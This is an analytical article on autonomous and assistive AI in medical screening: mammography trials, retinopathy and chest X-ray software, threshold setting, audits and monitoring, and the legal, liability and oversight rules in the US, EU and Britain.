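Three British studies tested AI without removing any human readings. In one of them, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple workflow settings* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026), an Aberdeen screening service kept ordinary double reading for all 10,889 women and used AI as an extra check afterwards. The software flagged 1,345 examinations that the readers had not recalled. Radiologists reviewed these, usually for less than 30 seconds each, recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers. In four of these 11 cases, radiologists had already discussed the woman's images and decided against a recall.

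The researchers then simulated what would have happened if AI had replaced the second reader whenever it agreed with the first that the images were normal. Together with the extra check, this would have found 10.4% more cancers than double reading, with about the same number of recalls. It would have saved 31% of readings if one radiologist settled each disputed case, or 25% if two did. However, a simulation can't show whether the first readers would work differently if they knew that no colleague would read the images after them. About one in ten examinations also fell outside the software's intended use, so it couldn't read them.

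The other two British studies point to practical difficulties. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, 22 readers settled 8,732 disputed cases from 50,000 women whose later history the researchers knew. The AI did about as well as a human second reader. The 22 readers dismissed many of its false alarms, which prevented unnecessary recalls, but they also overruled it on some cancers that came to light later.

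The other study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's software on past mammograms and then ran it at 12 sites without letting it affect care. The new examinations differed enough from the old ones that the software needed a new threshold for calling a mammogram suspicious. A service that gives one of the two readings to AI therefore also needs someone to supervise the system as a whole and notice when it starts flagging too many women or too few.

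The largest trial, EDITH, will test whether AI can let one specialist instead of two review most mammograms. NHS England announced in November 2026 that recruitment had started in Cambridge, the first of 30 sites. Nearly 700,000 women are due to take part over three years. A clinical director at NHS England promised that "every scan will still be seen by a specialist".

### The workload for 100,000 women

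The table below scales each study's results to 100,000 women. It counts each consensus discussion as two readings in Sweden and three in Germany, one for each radiologist present (three is the minimum in Germany). It assumes all readings take the same time and doesn't count the software's work. The MASAI rows use the first 80,000 women, for whom Lång and colleagues report the number of discussions.

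| Workflow | First and second readings | Discussions | Total human readings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists | 200,000 | 7,384 | 214,800 | |
| ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist and AI | 100,000 | 8,946 | 117,900 | −45% |
| MASAI, double reading | 200,000 | 3,938 | 207,900 | |
| MASAI, AI chooses one or two readers | 108,000 | 3,960 | 115,900 | −44% |
| PRAIM, double reading | 200,000 | 11,110 | 233,300 | |
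| PRAIM, normal tags and safety net | 200,000 | 11,270 | 233,800 | About the same |

The two Swedish designs save almost the same amount of work. The additional discussions in ScreenTrustCAD reduce the saving only slightly. Even if each discussion took five times as long as an ordinary reading, together they would take as much time as about 16,000 of the 100,000 readings saved.

The AI used in PRAIM did not reduce the number of readings, although it may have saved time. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations the AI tagged normal and 67 seconds on the others. But clearly normal mammograms are quicker to read anyway, and the researchers could not measure how long radiologists took without AI.

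Large cuts in readings save less of radiologists' working time than these percentages suggest. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading mammograms?*, a Norwegian study, estimates that a reading takes 30 to 60 seconds. At that rate, 100,000 readings take about 830 to 1,670 hours, or five to ten months of one radiologist's time. The study concludes that halving the readings would have a low to moderate effect on radiologists' total workload, because they also examine women with symptoms and do other work.

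NHS England says that AI could free up "hundreds of radiologists and other specialists". De Vries and colleagues cite an average of 59 seconds per reading. At that rate, removing one reading from each of 2.1 million screenings would save about 34,000 hours a year, roughly the work of 18 full-time readers. This might give hundreds of specialists some hours back each, which would still be useful, but it would not add hundreds of staff to the health service.

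### Assistance or replacement

Using AI in place of one of two readers replaces part of the screening service's human work. In MASAI, 92% of the women in the AI group had one human reading instead of the previous two, and the service needed fewer radiologist hours. The AI's role in each woman's screening was closer to assistance, because a radiologist still read her mammogram and could recall her whatever the software's score.

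The remaining radiologist can check the software's result against the mammogram, but the workflow affects how independent that radiologist's judgement is. In ScreenTrustCAD the radiologist read without knowing the AI's result, whereas in MASAI the radiologist saw a low score before looking at the images, which risks automation bias. MASAI's software also assigned some women one reader instead of two, and nobody reviewed that decision.

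Good results with one reader do not show that a programme could manage with none. Among the first 40,000 women in MASAI's AI group, radiologists found six cancers in the 30,464 with scores of 1 to 7. That is only about one in 5,000 examinations, but a programme without readers would have missed these cancers. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened in PRAIM if nobody had read the examinations tagged normal. Human readings would have fallen by 56.7% and recalls by 15%, and the programme would still have found 16.7% more cancers than double reading, slightly below the 17.6% it achieved when radiologists read those examinations too.

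The calculation assumes that radiologists found every cancer a reader could have found in the tagged examinations. In the AI group they found 20 cancers in 154,891 tagged examinations, or 13 per 100,000. In the control group, where radiologists read without Vara's viewer, they found 25 in 107,164, or 23 per 100,000. The numbers are small and the groups were not randomized, so the difference may be due to chance or to differences between the groups. But it is also what one would expect if the tag made radiologists look less carefully, in which case PRAIM underestimates what an attentive reader would add. TechRepublic's *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist’s Review* (2026) reports that Vara received a European certificate in September 2026 to clear such examinations with no reader.

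## AI that reports some examinations with no reader

Vara's certificate of September 2026 permits giving a woman a normal result from a mammogram that nobody has read, which none of the screening studies in Sweden, Germany or Britain tried. This applies only to examinations that the software classifies as clearly normal, and at least one radiologist still reads each of the others.

Software in such an arrangement has bounded autonomy. It decides alone only for a specified patient group, imaging equipment and finding, and it passes every other case to a person. A clinic can enforce the limits on patients and equipment itself, for example by never sending the software images from an unapproved camera. The limit on findings is harder to enforce because the software has to identify the cases it cannot settle.

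### Diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness, and treatment works best when it starts early. Yet fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as guidelines recommend, according to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018).

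Their trial tested IDx-DR, the retinal test, on 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten American primary care sites. Staff who had never photographed an eye received four hours of training and then took two photographs of each eye. The software either detected more-than-mild retinopathy, did not detect it, or rejected the photographs as too poor to judge.

For the reference standard, professional photographers took wider, stereoscopic photographs of the same eyes. They also took optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which use light to make cross-sectional images of the retina. Expert readers who did not know the software's results then graded the images. The table covers the 852 participants with a completed grading based on the photographs.

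| IDx-DR result | Disease by the reference standard | No disease by the reference standard |
|---|---|---|
| Detected | 173 | 65 |
| Not detected | 25 | 556 |
| Images too poor | 10 | 23 |

Among patients who got a result, sensitivity was 87% and specificity 90%. Another 40 participants had no completed grading. If the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 81%. The manufacturer funded the trial, but an outside contractor locked the software beforehand and blocked the company's access to the software and the results until the data were final.

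Of the 581 people the software cleared, 25 had the disease, or 43 per 1,000. Most of the missed disease was not an immediate danger to sight. With OCT results included, 51 participants had retinopathy or swelling that threatened their vision, and the software flagged 47 of them. It flagged all 16 with the most advanced form. The FDA also instructs doctors to encourage patients with a negative result to retake the test later, which could catch disease the first test missed.

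Some of the missed disease may not have been visible in the software's photographs, which covered less than half as much of the retina as the reference photographs. An almost identical version of the software had reached a sensitivity of 97% in a laboratory study in which experts graded the same photographs that it analysed. A hospital comparing two products therefore needs to know which reference standard each was tested against.

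The rule for poor images is an essential part of the product. If the software rejects the photographs, the operator tries again, for up to three attempts in all. If these all fail, the operator widens the patient's pupils with eye drops and makes up to three more attempts. About 65% of participants needed only one set of photographs, and about 24% needed the drops.

Some patients still get no result. Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, which reproduces the FDA's decision summary, warns that such a patient may have sight-threatening retinopathy or another problem, such as a cataract, and should see an eye specialist. In the trial, 33 patients got no result, and ten of them had retinopathy. Software that treated unreadable photographs as normal would have missed all ten, raising the number of missed cases from 25 to 35.

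The FDA authorised IDx-DR in April 2018 for adults with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy, and only with one model of camera. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI the agency had authorised in any field of medicine. Digital Diagnostics now sells it as LumineticsCore. According to *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*, the system delivers the result during the visit and sends it directly to the patient's electronic record. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) studied a competing system, AEYE-DS, in three prospective studies with more than 1,200 patients, reported in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*. Some of these researchers work for the maker of AEYE-DS.

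Developers can also test an update on stored images, without photographing new patients. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* describes how the company evaluated a later version on data from 850 participants in the original trial. This kind of test can show whether the new version performs as well as the previous one on the old photographs, but not whether clinics now take photographs of the same quality.

Retinopathy is unusually well suited to this kind of autonomy because the software looks for only one disease, an eye specialist examines everyone it flags, and many of the patients it clears would otherwise have had no eye examination that year.

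### Normal chest X-rays

A chest X-ray can show dozens of conditions, so software has to rule out all of them before it reports the X-ray as normal. ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received a CE mark in 2022 to report X-rays on which it finds no abnormality. It leaves the others to radiologists.

Plesner and colleagues in Denmark tested ChestLink in 2023 on past X-rays of about 1,500 hospital patients. ChestLink flagged about 99% of the abnormal X-rays but cleared only 28% of the normal ones. Most of the patients had abnormal X-rays, so ChestLink could have reported only about 8% of all the examinations on its own. In 2024 the same group tested another company's software at several thresholds. It could clear between a quarter and a half of the unremarkable X-rays while flagging at least 98% of the others. However, the abnormalities it missed tended to be more serious than those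 radiologists missed. Both studies used images that radiologists had already reported, so the software did not affect any patient's care.

Some manufacturers claim a higher figure, saying they automate 15% to 40% of daily chest X-ray reports, according to a white paper by the market research firm Signify Research that Oxipit republished in 2024. Both sets of figures could be correct, because the saving depends on the share of X-rays that are normal. Software that clears 28% of normal X-rays would report about 8% of all examinations in a hospital where 28% are normal, but 22% in a clinic where 80% are normal.

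Radiologists also disagree about what "normal" means. Participants in the white paper's panel discussions pointed out that few scans are truly normal, and some preferred to divide them into "clinically relevant" and "non-clinically relevant". Using these categories would let software clear more X-rays, but the decision would be harder. A little fluid around the lung may be expected after heart surgery but worrying in another patient, and the X-ray alone does not show which case applies.

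Adoption has been slow. More than two years after ChestLink received its CE mark, the panel expected autonomous AI to come into use in three to seven years. European hospitals had run several pilots, many of them on past images. British radiation rules were one obstacle to adoption. The participants were optimistic about the technology, but one radiologist said that hospitals under daily pressure would not want to retrain staff even for software that was "100% effective".

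### Normal mammograms

Screening mammograms are better suited to this approach than hospital X-rays, because the software has one main disease to rule out and the great majority of women do not have it. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* gives Vara's estimate that about 97% of the images are normal.

AITIC, a trial in Córdoba, Spain, tested this approach with Transpara, the software used in MASAI. Transpara gave each examination a risk score. The experimental strategy sent only examinations scoring above 7 to readers, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs (AITIC)*. Two radiologists read these with AI support, and the rest counted as normal. Every examination also had standard double reading without AI, so no woman depended on the experimental strategy, and the researchers could see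 which cancers it would have missed.

Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports results for 31,301 women screened between 2022 and 2024. The AI strategy removed 63.6% of the readings. It found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.3 under standard double reading, but it recalled 5.5% of women instead of 4.8%, or about seven more recalls for each additional cancer. With three-dimensional mammography, detection and recalls stayed about the same.

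The extra cancers came from the AI-supported reading of the 36% of examinations that were not cleared. Clearing can't have directly added any, since a cancer in an examination that nobody reads is missed. A programme could give its readers the same support and still have them read every examination. Clearing may help indirectly if it gives readers more time for difficult cases, but AITIC did not test this separately.

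ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, reports in *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) that the AI strategy missed 11 cancers and standard reading missed 54. That is a difference of 43, but the detection rates imply that the AI strategy found only about 30 more cancers. The 11 may include only cancers in examinations that the AI cleared, not those that readers missed in the rest.

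If so, the cleared group contained about 0.55 cancers per 1,000 examinations. In MASAI, radiologists found only about 0.2 per 1,000 among women with scores of 1 to 7. The Swedish radiologists could see the low score before they read the mammogram, whereas two Spanish radiologists searched without it. Seeing the score may have led the Swedish radiologists to overlook some cancers. The gap could also be due to chance, since the numbers are so small, or to differences between the two populations.

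Only one of the two standard readers had spotted the cancer in 10 of the 11 cases (91%) that the AI strategy missed, so a single reader would have found about six of the 11 on average. Clearing examinations with AI alone would therefore add fewer missed cancers in a country where only one radiologist reads each mammogram, but it would also save fewer readings, because the software would replace one reading per examination instead of two.

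ScreenPoint Medical states that neither its FDA clearance nor its CE certificate covers autonomous use of Transpara. Vara's certificate does cover autonomous use of Vara's software, which it places in class IIb. It allows the software to report clearly normal examinations in organised screening, but not examinations of women with symptoms.

Vara cites PRAIM as important evidence, but The Next Web points out that the study tested a different use of the software, in which radiologists still read every examination. AITIC is more direct evidence about clearing, although it tested a competitor's product.

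Although the product can be sold, national guidelines have to allow its use before screening programmes can adopt it. The Next Web reported in early September that Vara did not expect anyone to switch immediately.

The United States does not seem to have a comparable breast product. Vara describes its software as the first breast AI certified anywhere to report screening examinations as normal without a radiologist. American products that sound similar do less. In a July table of breast AI, DenseBreast-info (2026) lists cmTriage and MammoScreen as cleared by the FDA for triage. Triage devices leave the reading to a clinician, as do the FDA's other main types of radiology device for finding disease.

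### Where to set the threshold

Software that clears examinations usually gives each one a score, and someone has to choose the threshold below which no person reads the examination. A higher threshold clears more examinations, including more that contain disease.

*AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* shows this for 99,489 past examinations from Norway's screening programme, in which radiologists had found 688 cancers. The researchers calculated how many of those cancers the programme would have missed under different rules.

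| Examinations cleared | Share of all examinations | Cancers cleared | Cancers per 1,000 cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores 1 to 5 | 55.4% | 15 (2.2%) | 0.27 |
| Scores 1 to 7 | 70.8% | 21 (3.1%) | 0.30 |
| Scores 1 to 7, or 1 to 9 in denser breasts | 77.0% | 33 (4.8%) | 0.43 |

The averages in the last column do not show how quickly the rate of missed cancers rises between rules. Moving from the first rule to the second clears another 15,297 examinations and misses six more cancers, or one in about 2,550. Moving from the second to the third clears only 6,172 more and misses another 12, or one in about 510. A programme choosing a threshold should look at the additional cancers missed at each step, because the large number of easy cases keeps the overall rate low even when the rate among the newly cleared examinations is much higher.

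An earlier feasibility study, *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening*, found a less favourable trade-off. Clearing examinations with scores up to 5 removed 47% of the readings but left 7% of the cancers unread, while clearing those with scores up to 2 removed 17% of the readings and left 1% of the cancers unread. The software may have improved since then, but the two studies are hard to compare because about a quarter of the examinations in the earlier one contained cancer.

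Researchers have sometimes set the threshold according to how much work they wanted to save. In one simulation listed in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, they chose a threshold in advance because it would clear about half of the examinations. A programme could instead decide how many missed cancers it would accept and clear only as many examinations as that limit allows. This makes the medical judgement explicit, but it requires a good estimate of the miss rate, which is hard to obtain.

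An invented programme shows why. It screens 100,000 women, and radiologists reading every mammogram would find 600 cancers. The software clears 60,000 examinations, which contain 3% of those cancers:

600 × 0.03 = 18 missed cancers

18 / 60,000 = 0.3 per 1,000 cleared examinations

If the software had cleared 60,000 women at random, about 360 of them would have had a detectable cancer, rather than 18. A woman it clears is therefore 20 times less likely to have one than the average woman in the programme, and her normal result is correct more than 99.9% of the time. But those 18 women no longer get the reading that would have found their cancer.

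### Supervising software that works alone

The programme's managers would want to know whether the number of missed cancers stays at 18. They could check by having radiologists audit a sample of the cleared mammograms.

A 5% audit would cover 3,000 of the 60,000 cleared examinations. Each of the 18 cancers has a 5% chance of being in the sample, so the audit should contain 0.9 cancers on average. The chance that it contains none is 40%, even if the auditors never overlook anything. If a fault in the software doubled the number of missed cancers to 36, the audit would still contain at most one about 46% of the time. A clean audit is therefore very weak evidence that the software is working properly.

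The programme would need to audit roughly 30,000 examinations, half of those the software cleared, to have about an 80% chance of noticing that the miss rate had doubled. With double reading, clearing 60,000 examinations saves 120,000 readings, so an audit with one reader per examination would use up only a quarter of the saving. Oxipit's white paper warns that the savings will shrink if physicians check many of the cases that AI reports.

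Auditing the examinations closest to the threshold would help only a little. In the Norwegian data, examinations with scores of 6 or 7 contained about 0.39 cancers per 1,000, compared with 0.27 for lower scores. An audit of 3,000 examinations with scores of 6 or 7 would contain slightly more than one cancer.

An audit helps the women in it more if radiologists read the sample before the results go out. Otherwise, when they find something the AI missed, the service has to contact a woman who has already been told that her mammogram was normal. Auditors who know that the AI cleared every examination in the sample may also search less carefully, so the service would do better to mix these examinations with ordinary cases.

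#### Automatic monitoring

Vara uses a monitoring system called ATMON, which sets the software's threshold for each screening site. It then tracks the mammography equipment, the health of the computer system, daily performance signals, and the site's cancer detection and recall rates. If these move outside set limits, ATMON can stop the software from clearing examinations at that site and send them all back to radiologists, according to TechRepublic.

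Setting the threshold separately for each site is sensible, since Google's mammography software also needed a new threshold when it moved from past examinations to working NHS sites. Monitoring can also catch some faults quickly. Suppose a site screens 100 women a day and the software normally clears 60 of them. After an update to the X-ray machine, the software starts to clear 66. Over ten working days it would clear about 660 examinations instead of 600, well outside the normal variation of about 30 either way, so the site could stop the software within two weeks.

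But a fault can double the number of missed cancers while barely affecting these signals. In the invented programme, 18 additional missed cancers would raise the number of cleared examinations from 60,000 to 60,018 and lower the number of cancers found from 582 to 564. Chance alone could easily move the number of cancers found by 47 in either direction. ATMON would probably reveal a broken detector or a badly chosen threshold long before a human audit did, but it would be unlikely to reveal that the software had become slightly worse at recognising one subtle kind of cancer.

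Combining data from many sites makes small changes easier to detect. Vara says its software handles more than 250,000 screenings a month, although The Next Web found a lower figure elsewhere in the company's material. If all the sites using it cleared 60% of examinations and audited 5% of the cleared ones, the audited examinations would include about 27 cancers a year at the miss rate in the example. A doubling of the miss rate across all sites would become noticeable within several months, but a fault at a single site could still go unnoticed in the combined data.

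Vara presents ATMON as the continuous human oversight that European law will require. People choose the limits and respond when the system stops, but the monitoring is automatic. An automatic stop also protects only the women screened after it. Women the faulty software cleared earlier already have their results, and the site would have to find their mammograms and have radiologists read them.

#### Cancer registries and AI registries

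A cancer registry records cancers diagnosed in a population, regardless of who found them. A programme can link the registry to its screening records to identify women who were diagnosed with cancer after the software cleared their mammograms. Radiologists can then re-read those mammograms to judge whether the cancer was visible. This is the best available check on the software's misses because it does not depend on the software or on an auditor choosing the right examination.

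It is slow, though, because screening intervals are typically two or three years, and a programme could clear many thousands of women before it had complete results for the first group. The totals are not very sensitive either. At the rate in MASAI's control group, 100,000 women would have about 176 interval cancers, and chance could move that number by about 26 either way, so all 18 missed cancers could appear as interval cancers without producing an unusual total. In practice, some of them would be found only at the next screening, so a programme has to count those too.

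The American College of Radiology runs a registry for AI called Assess-AI. Participating hospitals send it results from their AI software, and it compares them with the radiologists' reports. It can show a hospital how often the two disagree and whether the software does worse there than at other hospitals. The comparison requires no additional reading because a radiologist already reports every examination.

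When no radiologist reads an examination, the software's result is the final report, so comparing the two would show 100% agreement however many cancers the software missed. A registry could still make this comparison for examinations passed on to readers, but these reveal mainly false alarms. Missed disease is among the examinations the software cleared, so the hospital would have to supply audit readings or later diagnoses for those.

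Removing the reader therefore also removes the easiest way to get information about the software. In PRAIM, radiologists found cancers in examinations that the software had tagged normal, which helped show how often the tag was wrong. If the software had cleared those examinations automatically, nobody would have found the cancers at that screening, and the software would have appeared more accurate.

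### Findings outside the software's remit

Software built to detect only retinopathy is not designed to report other diseases that a specialist checking the same photograph could notice.

In the IDx-DR trial, expert readers noted an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, in 11 participants. The software returned a negative result for six, and Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two of those six had some form of glaucoma. Another 26 participants had deposits or thinning in the retina that can indicate macular degeneration, an age-related loss of central vision. The software's result was also negative for 13 of these participants. The other participants with these signs got a positive result for retinopathy, so they would have seen an eye specialist anyway.

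These did not count as errors in the trial, which tested only for diabetic eye disease. The FDA deals with the problem through warnings. The product's instructions state that it does not screen for glaucoma and that people with diabetes should see an eye care provider for that. But the warning has to reach the patient, and someone who has just had both eyes photographed and received a negative result may reasonably think their eyes are healthy.

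How much a patient loses when IDx-DR misses glaucoma depends on what would have happened without the software. Someone who had skipped eye examinations for years loses nothing and may gain a diagnosis of retinopathy, but someone who takes the test instead of a yearly visit to a specialist loses a real chance of having the glaucoma found.

Without the software, a radiologist would usually read a hospital patient's chest X-ray. A doctor may order the X-ray to look for pneumonia, and the radiologist may also notice a nodule or a broken rib. Software that clears X-rays without a radiologist has to check for all of these. Software that checks for more findings ignores fewer, but it also refers more X-rays to a radiologist and so clears fewer.

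Mammograms fall somewhere between the two. Breast screening is meant to find breast cancer, but a radiologist may also notice an enlarged lymph node in the armpit, which can be a sign of another illness. If no radiologist reads the mammogram, that finding could be missed. A cancer registry would reveal the miss only if the illness was a cancer, and an audit would reveal it only if the auditors also recorded findings other than breast cancer.

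## What law, liability and payment require of the human

Vara's certificate allows the company to sell software that clears mammograms on its own. It does not permit every screening programme to use the software that way, or settle who is liable for a cancer the software misses or who is paid for the result. Different bodies decide these questions, though people often treat them as a single legal question.

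| Question | Who decides in the United States | Who decides in Europe |
|---|---|---|
| May a company sell the device for this use? | The FDA | A notified body, for most devices |
| May a clinic use it without a clinician? | Federal mammography rules and state licensing law | Radiation law, screening guidelines and, from 2028, the AI Act |
| Who answers for an error? | Mostly state courts | National courts |
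| Who gets paid? | Medicare and private insurers | National health systems and insurers |

A favourable answer to one question proves little about the others. For example, the AMA's *How CPT® codes pave the path for AI in clinical practice* warns that a billing code is not an endorsement of a service or a guarantee of payment for it.

### What the FDA's permission covers

The intended use that the FDA authorises for a device also defines the user's role. MammoScreen 4, for example, marks and scores suspicious areas on mammograms. According to the wording reproduced by Innolitics, it assists radiologists in interpreting the images, and decisions about a patient should not be based solely on its analysis.

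AuntMinnie's *FDA finalizes easier rules for CADe software* explains that the labelling of detection software must describe the intended patients and reading protocol. The manufacturer must also show that readers perform better with the device when they follow its instructions. These results don't show how the software would perform without a reader, so a company that wanted to sell it for autonomous use would need new evidence and a new authorisation.

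These limits bind the manufacturer more tightly than the hospital. American law generally lets doctors use a legally sold device for purposes outside its label, and the FDA does not regulate medical practice. If a hospital stopped reading the scans that its triage software did not flag, it would go against the product's instructions, but the main legal obstacles would be licensing rules and the risk of a lawsuit.

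Some software that advises doctors is not legally a medical device at all. Congress set the conditions in 2016, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies them. The FDA issued this guidance on 29 January to replace a version only three weeks old. To escape regulation as a device, software must meet all four conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a signal or pattern from a system that takes measurements from the body.
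2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or makes recommendations about them.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

The first condition keeps nearly all imaging AI under regulation. The FDA lists enhancing an image, measuring it and locating a suspected nodule among the functions that do not meet it. Image reconstruction does not meet it either, because the FDA counts a CT scanner and its image-generating software in its guidance as a system that acquires signals.

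The fourth condition is the closest thing in American device law to a test of whether a person can check the software. It is never applied to imaging AI, which already fails the first condition because of the type of input it uses. An organ outline that a reader can check at a glance fails, as does a coronary flow estimate that nobody can check by eye. A rule based on the type of input is at least easy to apply, and it means the FDA does not have to rely on a manufacturer's assurance that radiologists will notice mistakes, the claim it rejected in the Harrison.ai petition.

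The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that works only from a radiologist's findings to propose a summary with a specific diagnostic recommendation. If the same software also analysed the image to produce the findings, it would remain a regulated device. Bill Lotter, a researcher at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, told Carey in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* that the earlier guidance would have treated the summary software as a device too. He expects the change to allow many uses of large language models, but warns that a professional may fail to catch a wrong recommendation.

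The distinction makes some sense because radiologists can check a summary against findings they have just written, whereas checking a draft made from the image means reading the scan again. But the FDA's condition for the summary software is that a professional "should" review, revise and finalise the text, and a signature would appear to satisfy it. The policy also only states how the agency intends to use its powers, so it could change again.

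### The physician named on an American mammogram

Mammography is the clearest case of American law requiring a human reader, whatever the FDA decides about a device. The eCFR's *Quality standards*, the federal rules for mammography clinics, require every report to name the physician who interpreted the images. The Code of Federal Regulations (2016) defines an interpreting physician as a licensed physician who interprets mammograms and meets the federal qualifications.

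Before working independently, that physician needs a state licence, board certification or at least three months of formal training, and 60 hours of education in mammography. Most physicians must also have interpreted 240 examinations under supervision within six months. After that, they must interpret 960 examinations every two years, or about nine a week, and continue their education. Software cannot hold the licence, so an American clinic could not issue a mammogram report on its authority alone. The rules also require devices used in mammography to have met the FDA's requirements for "that intended use", which makes it harder for a clinic to use triage software as a replacement reader.

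These rules predate modern AI, but the FDA kept the requirement for a qualified physician when it revised the mammography rules in March 2023, according to its *Mammography Quality Standards Act and Regulation Amendments*. *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology* dates the agency's first approval of computer-aided detection to 1998, about 25 years before that revision.

The rules do much more to ensure that physicians are competent than to ensure that they check carefully. They do not set a minimum reading time or require the physician to look at the images before seeing the AI's marks. Every clinic must run an audit that compares positive mammograms with biopsy results, which provides some feedback, but cancers that a physician missed enter the audit mainly if the clinic later hears about them.

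If the United States ever allowed software to clear mammograms, the experience requirement would need to be reconsidered too. If the software left as few examinations for radiologists as in the Spanish trial, a clinic would have to perform about 2,640 examinations per radiologist every two years for each to read the required 960. Radiologists in small clinics might lose their qualification, and those who kept it would see far fewer normal mammograms.

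### What class IIb means in Europe

EU device law classifies diagnostic software by the harm that decisions based on it could cause. The software is class IIa by default, class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. A missed breast cancer can be fatal, so assessors have to judge how directly the software's output contributes to such an outcome.

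A device's class does not show whether a clinician takes part. According to The Next Web, Vara's earlier certificates were also for class IIb, although radiologists read every examination under them. a2z-Drafter, whose reports a radiologist is supposed to review, is in the same class. A hospital has to read the intended purpose on the certificate and in the instructions to find out which uses the manufacturer may sell the product for.

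National guidelines can still rule out that use, and Vara acknowledges that some of its customers' guidelines do. The company expects the certificate to give guideline writers something concrete to consider.

### What the AI Act asks for

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems. These include AI medical devices that need a notified body's assessment, so most imaging AI falls within the category. Article 14 requires manufacturers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to:

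- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop the system safely.

The Act does not ban autonomous medical AI, although some writers claim that it does not accept it. It requires oversight to suit the system's risks, "level of autonomy" and context, which implies that high-risk systems can differ in autonomy. Overseers need the listed abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". For remote biometric identification systems, Article 14 generally forbids anyone to act on a match until at least two people have separately verified it. The legislators could therefore have required a human check of each result from medical devices, but did not.

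Vara describes the Act as requiring a person "on the loop", and its monitoring system, ATMON, fits the duties to monitor and to stop the system quite well. The best argument against Vara's reading is that the Act also requires a person to be able to override a result in any particular situation. A doctor could in theory open a mammogram that Vara's software has cleared, but nobody looks at it, so nobody has a reason to override the result. ATMON doesn't give anyone a realistic chance to reverse a particular wrong result.

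The more plausible reading of Article 14 is that the Act accepts system-level supervision where checking each case is impossible or disproportionate. If the article instead required a person to be able to recognise and reverse every wrong output, AI reconstruction would fail more clearly than Vara's software, since a radiologist can at least reread a mammogram the software has cleared. No court has yet had to decide between these readings, because the duties do not yet apply.

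They will begin later than the EU first planned. The 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, delayed the start to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives an earlier date, 2 December 2027, for the other main group of high-risk systems, which the Act lists by use. That list includes systems for triaging emergency patients, so the earlier date could arguably apply to some imaging triage software.

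The Act does not yet require human oversight, as The Next Web points out. Vara's press release correctly says that the Act "will require" it, but the company's blog post describes it as a current requirement. The Act also generally exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, until a manufacturer significantly changes their design. So for the next two years, patients depend mostly on device law and national rules.

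### Who must evaluate an exposure

X-rays, CT scans and mammograms expose people to ionising radiation, and separate laws govern that exposure. EU Directive 2013/59/Euratom requires a practitioner to take clinical responsibility for each medical exposure, including the clinical evaluation of its outcome. A practitioner is a doctor, dentist or other health professional entitled under national law to take that responsibility. The directive does not clearly state whether the practitioner must personally look at the image or may take responsibility for a result produced by software.

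German law is more specific in some settings. A draft amendment from Germany's environment ministry (Bundesumweltministerium) deals with teleradiology, in which a doctor reads scans made at another site, and refers to a reading by a physician with the required expertise in radiation protection. That provision does not determine who must read an ordinary hospital X-ray. Breast screening has its own rules, which require two doctors to read each mammogram independently. Berlin-based Vara says that more than half of Germany's screening programme runs on its software. The programme would have to change its rules before it could use the new certificate.

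The BfS's *Überprüfung der Brustkrebsfrüherkennung mittels Röntgenmammographie* (2025), a review of breast screening by Germany's radiation protection office, cites another German legal rule, which allows radiation on people only if the benefit outweighs the risk. This test concerns whether to take the X-ray, so it would count against autonomous reading only if the software missed so many cancers that screening was no longer worth the radiation.

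In Britain, the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017 require the employer to ensure that someone records a clinical evaluation of each exposure. The person who makes the evaluation acts as an "operator" and must have adequate training and the employer's authorisation. An operator can be a radiographer or a doctor, but the training requirement is hard to apply to software. A British hospital that bought ChestLink could not rely on its CE mark to show that an X-ray unread by a human had received the required evaluation.

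Radiation rules do not apply to MRI, ultrasound or photographs of the retina. This is one more reason IDx-DR was an easier candidate for autonomy than chest X-ray software. It also means these rules do not protect patients from errors in MRI reconstruction.

### Who answers for an error

A common proposal is that clinicians should be responsible for errors made with assistive AI, and developers for errors made by autonomous AI. In *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI*, Abramoff, Tobey and Char include the developer's liability in their definition of autonomous medical AI.

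The proposal suits the retinal test because a family doctor cannot judge the photographs, while the developer chose the training data, set the threshold and ran the trial. A developer that has to pay for errors also has a good reason to prevent them. Abramoff founded the company that sells the test, so he was offering to place a burden on his own company, though accepting it also makes the test easier to sell. However, a definition does not bind a court, and a developer's promise is only as reliable as the contracts and insurance behind it.

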